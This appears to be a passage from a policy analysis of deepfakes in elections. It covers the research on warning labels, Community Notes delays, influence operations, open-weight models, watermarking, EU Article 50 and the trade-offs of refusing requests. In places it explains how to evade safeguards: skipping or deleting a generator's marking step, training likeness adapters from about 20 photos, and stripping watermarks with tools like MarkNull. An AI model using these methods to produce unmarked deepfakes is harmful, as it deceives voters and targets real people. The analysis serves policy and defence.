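Larger experiments also found that warnings only partly work. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants, in which a deepfake witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. The warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people who read it still thought the politician guiltier than people who never saw the video did. Adding a voiceover that described the witness as a convicted fraudster helped, but the voiceover and warning together removed only about half of the video's effect.

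The test favored labels, because the warning filled the screen for at least five seconds and also said the content was "likely to be false", which the EU's label doesn't say. Spearing and colleagues suggest that a correction leaves a gap in the story, such as who was driving the car, and that people fill it with whatever information they have. If so, the mayor would do better to explain who made the clip and why than just to point to the label.

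Damage to reputation also seems to outlast corrections. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they showed, and fact-checks did not fully undo the harm.

### Side effects on unlabelled and truthful posts

The German experiment also tested Stewart and Littau's worry that labels make viewers less suspicious of unlabelled fakes. People who saw labels on some AI images rated the unlabelled images 0.057 standard deviations more authentic, about a fifth of the size of the labels' direct effect. The increase was clearest for real photographs, where it does no harm. It was smaller for unlabelled AI images and could be due to chance.

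Even a small increase could matter if few fakes have labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered the perceived authenticity of an AI image by 0.091, while unlabelled AI images gained about 0.011. If both figures are right, the average change across all fakes is:

*change = −0.091 × labelling rate + 0.011 × (1 − labelling rate)*

The two effects cancel at a labelling rate of about 11%. Average belief falls by 0.023 at 33%, the rate for deepfakes in real feeds last August, but rises by 0.008 at 2.5%, the rate for deceivers in the earlier invented example. Labels could therefore make deceivers' fakes slightly more believable overall, because viewers who see honest users' labels learn to trust posts without them. This is only a possibility, because the 0.011 rise in belief in unlabelled posts is uncertain.

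Labels can also make people doubt true claims. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge true and false posts, some with AI images and some with human-made ones. Participants rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images.

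Overall, participants became slightly worse at telling true from false. Their sensitivity, a measure that is zero for someone who guesses, fell from 0.47 to 0.41. They apparently took "AI-generated" to mean "false". A deceiver could exploit this by putting a false caption on a real photograph, which needs no AI label.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports both side effects in two larger experiments with 11,044 participants in total. Labels made people less willing to believe and share political news posts even when the claims were true, and labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic.

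According to The Debrief, one study of text posts found that an AI label made accurate posts less credible and misinformation more credible. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* notes that the study used only text, in the setting of a Chinese platform. The image experiments found the opposite for false posts, so the result may not apply to deepfakes. Lin, who co-wrote the text study, suggests adding a second line to the label with a further disclaimer, which would bring a process label closer to a combined one.

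### Whether a label weakens satire

Two federal judges have written that a compulsory disclaimer would ruin a parody's humour. *I know it's a deepfake* (Lu and Yuan, 2024) provides the closest experimental evidence. In two experiments, 2,808 Americans watched deepfake parodies of politicians with opposing views on climate change, with or without an AI disclaimer at the start. The disclaimer affected how well viewers understood the video and whether they recognised it as parody, and both were related to how much they enjoyed it.

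This makes the judges' claim too simple as an account of how people respond to labels, whatever its legal merits. A label may spoil the joke for people who would have got it anyway, but help people who would have missed it. The net effect probably depends on how deadpan the satire is.

Labels may reduce satirists' audiences even if the joke still works. Copenhagen Business School reports experiments in which people engaged less with identical content whenever it was labelled AI-generated. The drop was smaller for content labelled "AI-enhanced" and largest for emotional material. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compares TikTok posts from before and after the platform made disclosure compulsory and also reports online experiments. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a later version of that work as evidence that labels can reduce engagement.

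That seems to conflict with Wittenberg and colleagues' finding that an "AI-generated" label barely changed intended sharing. But their study asked people what they would do with a single misleading post, whereas people mostly browse Instagram and TikTok for pleasure and may like AI-made entertainment less. If so, a labelling duty penalises satirists who obey it, because rivals who ignore it keep a larger audience.

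### Demotion, advertising and payment

A platform can also demote a fabrication, which means its recommendation system ranks the post lower. Fewer people then come across it, although anyone with the link can still open it. Facebook said in 2018 that demoting stories its fact-checkers had rated false cut their future views by more than 80%. That is the company's own figure, and it covers links and posts of all kinds, not deepfakes specifically.

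Demotion protects people who would have ignored a label, but it is less visible than removal, so a satirist may not know why few people saw a sketch. The EU's Digital Services Act addresses this by requiring platforms to tell users when they demote a post and why. In the United States, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in 2025 and replaced it with user-written notes, which don't trigger demotion.

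Adverts are easier to control than ordinary posts because a platform can check them before anybody sees them, and somebody has to pay for them. Both were true of the paid deepfakes of Rishi Sunak. A platform can also refuse a whole category of adverts, as Meta and Google did in October 2025 when they stopped selling political adverts in the EU, objecting to new transparency rules. A platform can enforce such a ban without judging whether an advert is AI-generated or satirical, but the ban also stops an honest candidate from paying to rebut a fake, which can still spread through unpaid posts.

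Withholding payment works on people who post fabrications for money. Suppose a creator earns $200 from a viral fake and would lose $3,000 in a 90-day suspension from payments, like the one X imposes for undisclosed AI war videos. Posting the fake is profitable on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 200 / 3,000, or about 7%, so a platform that misses most fakes might still deter this creator. It would not deter the rival's helper, who wants votes, or a fraudster who gets money from victims rather than from the platform.

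### User-written notes and their delays

On X, volunteers can write a Community Note that adds context to a misleading post. Other volunteers rate the note, and X shows it publicly only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. A note can give more information than a label. It can identify a clip as a parody and link to the original, or point out that a clip is fake even if an impressionist made it without AI.

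Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated the causal effect of visible notes and found that they reduce both engagement with false posts and their spread. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of four years of research, cites a drop of nearly 50% in reposts and more than 30% in replies and quotes. Notes also embarrass authors, who were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note than one whose note had stayed private, according to research described by the University of Rochester.

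Yet *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing the system had reduced overall engagement with misleading posts. The delay before a note appears may explain this. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), posts that get a helpful note get it after a median of 15.3 hours and an average of 65.7 hours. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, also found a median delay of more than 15 hours, and points out that most views come in the first few hours after posting.

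An invented example shows how much this costs. Suppose a fake gets half of its eventual views in the first five hours, half of the remainder in the next five, and so on. A note then halves all later views, or a demotion cuts them by 80%:

| When the platform acts | Views already received | Views a note prevents | Views a demotion prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 hour | 13% | 44% | 70% |
| After 5 hours | 50% | 25% | 40% |
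| After 15 hours | 88% | 6% | 10% |
| After 46 hours | Over 99% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Notes typically appear so late that even the stronger measure prevents only a tenth of the views. A label that software adds at upload would reach every viewer, which partly makes up for its weaker effect on each one.

The last row matches a real case. ISD sampled popular false claims about two American hurricanes in 2024 and found visible notes on only 10% of them. Those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear. Many notes never appear. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts and found that 87.9% never received enough ratings for a verdict.

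In 2025, X tried to speed up Community Notes by letting developers enrol AI note writers, as R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes an AI writer that proposed the first note on 60% of posts, which made helpful notes appear sooner and get more views. Human writers are still needed, since 41% of posts with a helpful note had none by an AI.

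But writing notes faster doesn't help if nobody rates them. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submissions grew by a factor of 1.59 between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Total ratings therefore grew by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03), and the shortage is now of raters rather than writers.

Many users don't wait for a note. *Asking Grok* (2026) studied posts on which people had asked X's chatbot, Grok, a question. In 85.7% of the cases where a helpful note eventually appeared, somebody had asked Grok before the note became visible. People who wanted to check a claim typically asked about six hours after the post, while the median time for a helpful note on these posts was 21 hours. Whether asking Grok helps depends on its accuracy, and a user who asks is already suspicious.

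### Coordinated accounts

Platforms can act against some influence operations without deciding whether any of the content is satire, because they can look for accounts that secretly work together instead. If fifty invented residents complain about the mayor, the platform may find that the same people control every account, that the names and photographs are false, and that the accounts posted the clip within minutes of each other.

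Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A family shares an internet connection, satirists use pseudonyms, and thousands of football fans post at the same moment after a goal. Suppose one group of accounts in 1,000 belongs to an operation, and each of the three signs is 20 times as common in operations as in innocent groups. One sign raises the odds that a group belongs to an operation from 1:999 to about 1:50. All three raise them to about 8:1, if the signs are independent.

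Meta's threat report for the first quarter of 2025 describes the removal of 658 Facebook accounts, 14 Pages and two Instagram accounts belonging to a network run from Romania. The operators posed as ordinary Romanians interested in sport, travel and local news, and commented on posts by politicians and news outlets. Some of the same personas had accounts on TikTok, X and YouTube, probably to look more convincing. Most of the comments got no response from real people. Meta could remove the network for its false identities and hidden coordination even if every comment was true or funny.

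AI providers can see preparations that never reach a platform. OpenAI's June 2025 threat report describes an operation, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write social media comments and an internal performance review explaining how its staff had set up and run the campaign. That spring, Anthropic reported on a commercial operation that used Claude to manage more than 100 personas and decide when each should like, share or comment on a post, though a platform would have seen only the resulting activity.

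Platforms have evidence that providers lack. They can compare logins across accounts, see who paid for adverts and measure how many real people responded. They also see posts written by hand or with another company's model. Platforms and providers need to tell each other what they find, because the personas stay up when a provider closes an operator's account, and an operator whose personas are removed by a platform can still generate new ones.

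None of this catches the rival's helper who posts the mayor clip once from a personal account. It also misses real supporters who openly agree to share the clip at the same time, because they are who they claim to be.

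## Open-weight models and content that carries no mark

The rival's helper can make the clip of the mayor with an open-weight model, whose developer can't refuse the request. This weakens the case for rules at generation. The clip may also carry no mark that a platform's software can read, which weakens the case for labels at publication.

### How good open-weight models are

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis shows people two outputs without saying which model made which, and converts their preferences into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that someone prefers the lower-rated model is:

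*chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap in scores / 400))*

Two equal models each win half of their comparisons, and a model 100 points behind wins about 36%.

| Output | Best open-weight model | Best hosted model | Chance that someone prefers the open one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (September 2026) | Qwen-Image-2.1: 1035 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst: 1195 | 28% |
| Video with sound, made from a picture (August 2026) | MiniMax H3: 1184 | Seedance 2.0: 1191 | 49% |
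| Speech (June 2026) | Fish Audio S2 Pro: 1117 | Fun-Realtime-TTS: 1219 | 36% |

Open-weight image models were about a year behind hosted models. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 scored about the same as Seedream 4.0, a hosted model from September 2025. But people may vote for the prettier picture or the one that follows the prompt more closely, so a lower score doesn't show that a model's fakes fool fewer viewers.

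The video result matters most for the mayor clip, because the user only has to supply a photograph of the mayor. In Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, MiniMax H3 was level with the best hosted models, allowing for sampling error. In a later ranking, *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, it apparently still matched two newer models, FLUX 3 Max and Seedance 2.5.

This is a recent change. In June, before the release of MiniMax H3, the best open-weight text-to-video model scored 976 and the best hosted ones 1211, according to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. Near-parity also depends on very few models, although one good model is enough for deceivers. In late November, *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* gave MiniMax H3 1159 points and Pika H3 Flex 1124, but the next model only 939.

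The speech scores, from Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* and *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026), measure how natural a voice sounds, not how well it imitates a particular person. A fraudster on a poor phone line may not need the most natural voice. For text, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, but faking an invoice doesn't require the best model of either kind.

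An open-weight model may be too large to fit in a home computer's memory. MiniMax also sells access to H3 at $4.80 per minute of video. Users of that service send their prompts to the company, which can refuse them or mark the resulting videos, as any other hosted provider can.

### Models made to imitate particular people

A general image model may not be able to produce a likeness of the mayor, but a user can add that ability. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the user leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones on pictures of the mayor. Other people can then download the additional parameters and use them with the original model.

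Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute found in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) that adapting an open-weight image model to depict a particular person can take as few as 20 images, about 15 minutes and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. A mayor's own website might supply enough photographs.

One study counted 34,439 model variants with the tag "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models. Users downloaded these variants 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. The download total doesn't show how many people made deepfakes or how many deepfakes they made, because one person may download fifty variants and use one of them to make a thousand pictures.

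This evidence is mostly about sexual images rather than elections. In a closer examination of 2,083 variants on Civitai and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 96% imitated women. The subjects of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" variants were mainly actors, musicians, performers in sexual content and internet personalities. Hawkins and colleagues did not list politics among the occupations. Some subjects were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

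### How much output has no mark

Developers of open-weight image models often supply watermarking as separate software that runs after the model. Anyone who runs the model can skip that step, and some companies that build products on it do.

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 image generators before the EU's duties applied. Nineteen (38%) put a machine-readable mark in at least some of their images, and nine (18%) put a visible notice on a deepfake. Eight of ten companies that ran their own models added machine-readable marks, but none of five open models did when the researchers used them through Hugging Face's built-in interface. Three of those five were versions of Stable Diffusion, whose developer, Stability AI, watermarked images on its own website.

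Those figures are now dated, since nearly every file in the September 2026 upload test had a machine-readable mark. But that test didn't include an open model running on the researchers' own computer, the setup in which a user can most easily leave the mark out.

It is hard to tell from a finished file whether an open-weight model made it. Rijsbosch and colleagues found visible AI markings inside 31 of 141 AI-generated or 3D-rendered social media posts. Of those 31, 14 had only Google's small Gemini symbol, so at least 14 posts seem to have come from one hosted service. The posts without markings may have come from open models, or from hosted tools whose marks somebody had removed. A missing platform label is equally weak evidence of which tool someone used.

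### What EU law requires of open-source developers

The AI Act exempts much free and open-source AI from its rules, but not from Article 50. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a free program that generates realistic video must mark its output, just like a commercial one. Article 50 does not apply to suppliers of components that are not themselves AI systems, such as models or software tools. A model becomes a system when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface.

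| Who does what | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| A developer publishes only a model's weights | None |
| A developer releases a complete open-source video generator | Mark the output |
| A company builds an app on a downloaded model and offers it under its own name | Mark the output |
| A private person uses a downloaded model to make a deepfake and posts it | None |

Components are exempt because someone who publishes weights doesn't control the programs that other people build around them, whereas the maker of an app can add metadata to every file. But this means the rival's helper could download the weights, write a simple program to run them and post an unmarked clip of the mayor, and the developer of the weights would have broken no duty under Article 50. The helper could get much the same result with the complete open-source generator by deleting the marking step from its code.

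The Commission encourages developers to build marking into their models where this is proportionate and feasible, partly because it would help app makers comply. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to reduce systemic risks, and marking may be part of that duty. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig proposed adding the most advanced image models to this category, so that the few companies able to build them would have to watermark at the source.

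### When refusals still prevent harm

Recall the 10,000 people who asked a hosted service for realistic clips of politicians, 200 of whom intended to deceive. Suppose the service refuses them all. Some deceivers give up. Others switch to an open-weight model, but some of those fail because they lack the hardware, skill or time. The number of deceptive clips that still appear is:

*clips = 200 × share who switch × share of switchers who succeed*

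The table compares a difficult switch, where people have to install and adapt a model themselves and 25% succeed, with an easy one, where a website does the work and 90% succeed:

| Deceivers who switch | Clips prevented, difficult switch | Clips prevented, easy switch |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 190 | 164 |
| 50% | 175 | 110 |
| 90% | 155 | 38 |

Even if 90% of the deceivers look for another tool, the refusal prevents most of the clips as long as switching is difficult. The objection that deceivers will use an open model is right only in the bottom right corner, where nearly all of them try to switch and succeed.

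The refusal also turns away 9,800 honest users. If no deceivers switch to another model, refusing does less harm than helping only if helping a deceiver is more than 49 times as bad as refusing an honest user. If some do switch and the refusal prevents only 38 clips, that threshold rises to 9,800 / 38, or about 258 times.

But honest users can switch too. If 81% of them also got their clips elsewhere, as the deceivers did in that corner of the table, only 1,862 would go without, and the ratio would return to 1,862 / 38 = 49, ignoring the time they spent looking. Switching therefore weakens the case for refusals mainly when deceivers are more likely than honest users to find another tool. Deceivers may well be more likely to, because they have votes or money to gain, although a television satire team probably has more technical skill than most of them.

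Narrow refusals are easier to justify than broad ones when deceivers can get their clips elsewhere. In the earlier example, 120 deceivers and 98 honest users asked for a clip that looked like leaked phone footage. If 81% of the deceivers succeeded elsewhere, refusing these requests would still prevent about 23 clips. Refusing would then be justified if helping a deceiver were at least about 4.3 times as bad as refusing an honest user, up from 0.8 times if no deceivers succeeded elsewhere.

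Most of the effort of switching to an open-weight model is in the initial setup. If setup takes ten hours, that works out to six minutes per clip for an influence operation that wants 100 clips, but the full ten hours for someone who wants only one. Refusals should therefore deter someone who wants a single clip more than they deter an organised campaign. They can also work by causing delay, since a clip that takes three days to make is useless against a candidate if the vote is in two days.

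The service could instead give everybody a marked clip. If a quarter of the deceivers' marks survived and the platform displayed half of those, 25 of the 200 deceptive clips would get labels. If a label halved a clip's effect, the 200 clips would do about as much harm as 188 unlabelled ones. That is more than the 162 that appear after a refusal in the table's worst case. Marking is thus a poor substitute for refusal against deceivers, but it lets the 9,800 honest users have their clips.

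### Duties on hosting sites and app makers

Lawmakers can't stop people from sharing weights, but they can make switching harder by regulating the places where most people would look. If 90% of deceivers try to switch and a crackdown on ready-made tools cuts the share who succeed from 90% to 60%, the number of deceptive clips falls from 162 to 108.

Model-hosting sites could better enforce the rules they already have. When Hawkins and colleagues examined the policies in early 2025, Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented, yet it hosted almost 200 of the deepfake variants. Civitai prohibited showing real people in suggestive contexts, but in practice the rule covered only the example pictures on the site, not pictures people made with a downloaded model. An uploader could choose a modest example and still advertise the model's real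 use through its tags.

Hawkins and colleagues recommend that hosts require evidence of consent and ban persistent offenders. One account had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" variants, almost 3% of the total. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material, so a host can screen uploads if it chooses to.

A consent rule suits sexual images better than political ones, because for political images it would need an exception for satire. The host would then have to judge a model's purpose with even less evidence than a platform has about a finished clip. Video models that work from a single photograph also reduce the need for a special variant, and hosting sites can't reasonably ban every model that accepts photographs.

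Duties on app makers, such as the EU's marking duty, affect people who can't install a model. In the 2025 test, only three of the 15 apps and websites that didn't disclose whose model they used marked any of their images, so marking could become much more common. Enforcement will be difficult, though, because only three of the 40 apps and websites tested outside Hugging Face had a provider in an EU country.

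A hosting site may also have a marking duty. Hugging Face lets visitors run some models in the browser, and Rijsbosch and colleagues suggested in 2025 that this might make it a provider as well as a host. It would then have to mark what visitors generate on the site, but not what they generate after downloading the weights.

### Marks built into the weights

A text watermark usually works by making certain words slightly more likely, so that a detector can later look for the pattern. A hosted service can add this pattern as it generates the answer, but a person running an open model can omit that step. A mark that came from the model itself would survive even if the user wrote a new program to run the model.

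*OpenMarkX* (2025) describes a method that trains the watermarking preference into the model's weights, so that ordinary use produces watermarked text. A simpler approach puts the preference into an adjustable term in the last layer, but many open models don't have that term, so users can easily find and remove the addition. The new method spreads the watermark across the weights during training and prepares the model to withstand weight changes that would weaken the mark. The experiments focus on text, with demonstrations on images and other outputs.

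This would make a mark harder to remove, and a casual user might never try. A skilled user could still retrain the model or try to strip the mark from the finished file. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites MarkNull, a technique that removes watermarks from AI-generated images. Capable models already released without built-in marks will also remain available, so a requirement for new models would help only gradually, as users moved to better ones.

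Hosts could speed this up by accepting only generators with built-in marks. In 2025, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig thought this approach promising because a handful of developers, including Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, supplied the models behind most of the tools that disclosed which model they used. The market is now less concentrated. Artificial Analysis lists open-weight image models from more than a dozen developers, and if one of them refused to add marks, people who want to deceive could use its model.

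### Signing genuine recordings

Authentication marks real recordings instead of fake ones. People with genuine recordings have a reason to keep the signatures that support them, whereas a deceiver wants to remove an "AI-made" label. Someone using an open-weight model can't forge a signature without the signer's key, however realistic the model's pictures become.

The town council could sign every official video, and residents would then have reason to distrust an unsigned announcement. That wouldn't help much with the mayor clip, which is presented as a secret recording. Nobody would expect a signature on it, and a real bribe filmed on an old phone wouldn't have one either. Someone could also play a fake on a good screen and film it with a camera that signs its recordings, which would give the fake a valid signature.

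Institutions can ask for evidence beyond the file itself. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* recommends that anyone receiving an image should record which detector they used, how they handled the file and how uncertain the result is, and then check primary source records. An insurer can inspect the car itself, and a court can ask for the phone that made the recording. A voter watching a clip can do neither, so authentication protects institutions better than it protects the public in the last days before an election.

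### Liability for whoever publishes

A publisher's liability doesn't depend on how the fabrication was made. The mayor can sue for defamation whether a hosted service, an open-weight model or an impressionist produced the voice.

Open-weight models make the culprit harder to find. If a hosted service made the clip, investigators may be able to ask the company which account received the file. If the helper made it at home with an open-weight model, that record doesn't exist, and investigators have to rely on the platform's login data, ad payments, or the helper's messages about the plan. A campaign with staff and a bank account leaves more of this evidence than one person with a new account.

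Liability also can't undo a vote. If the helper posts the clip anonymously from abroad two days before the election, the mayor's most useful option may be to ask the platform to remove it or limit its reach. The platform can do either without knowing which model made the clip.
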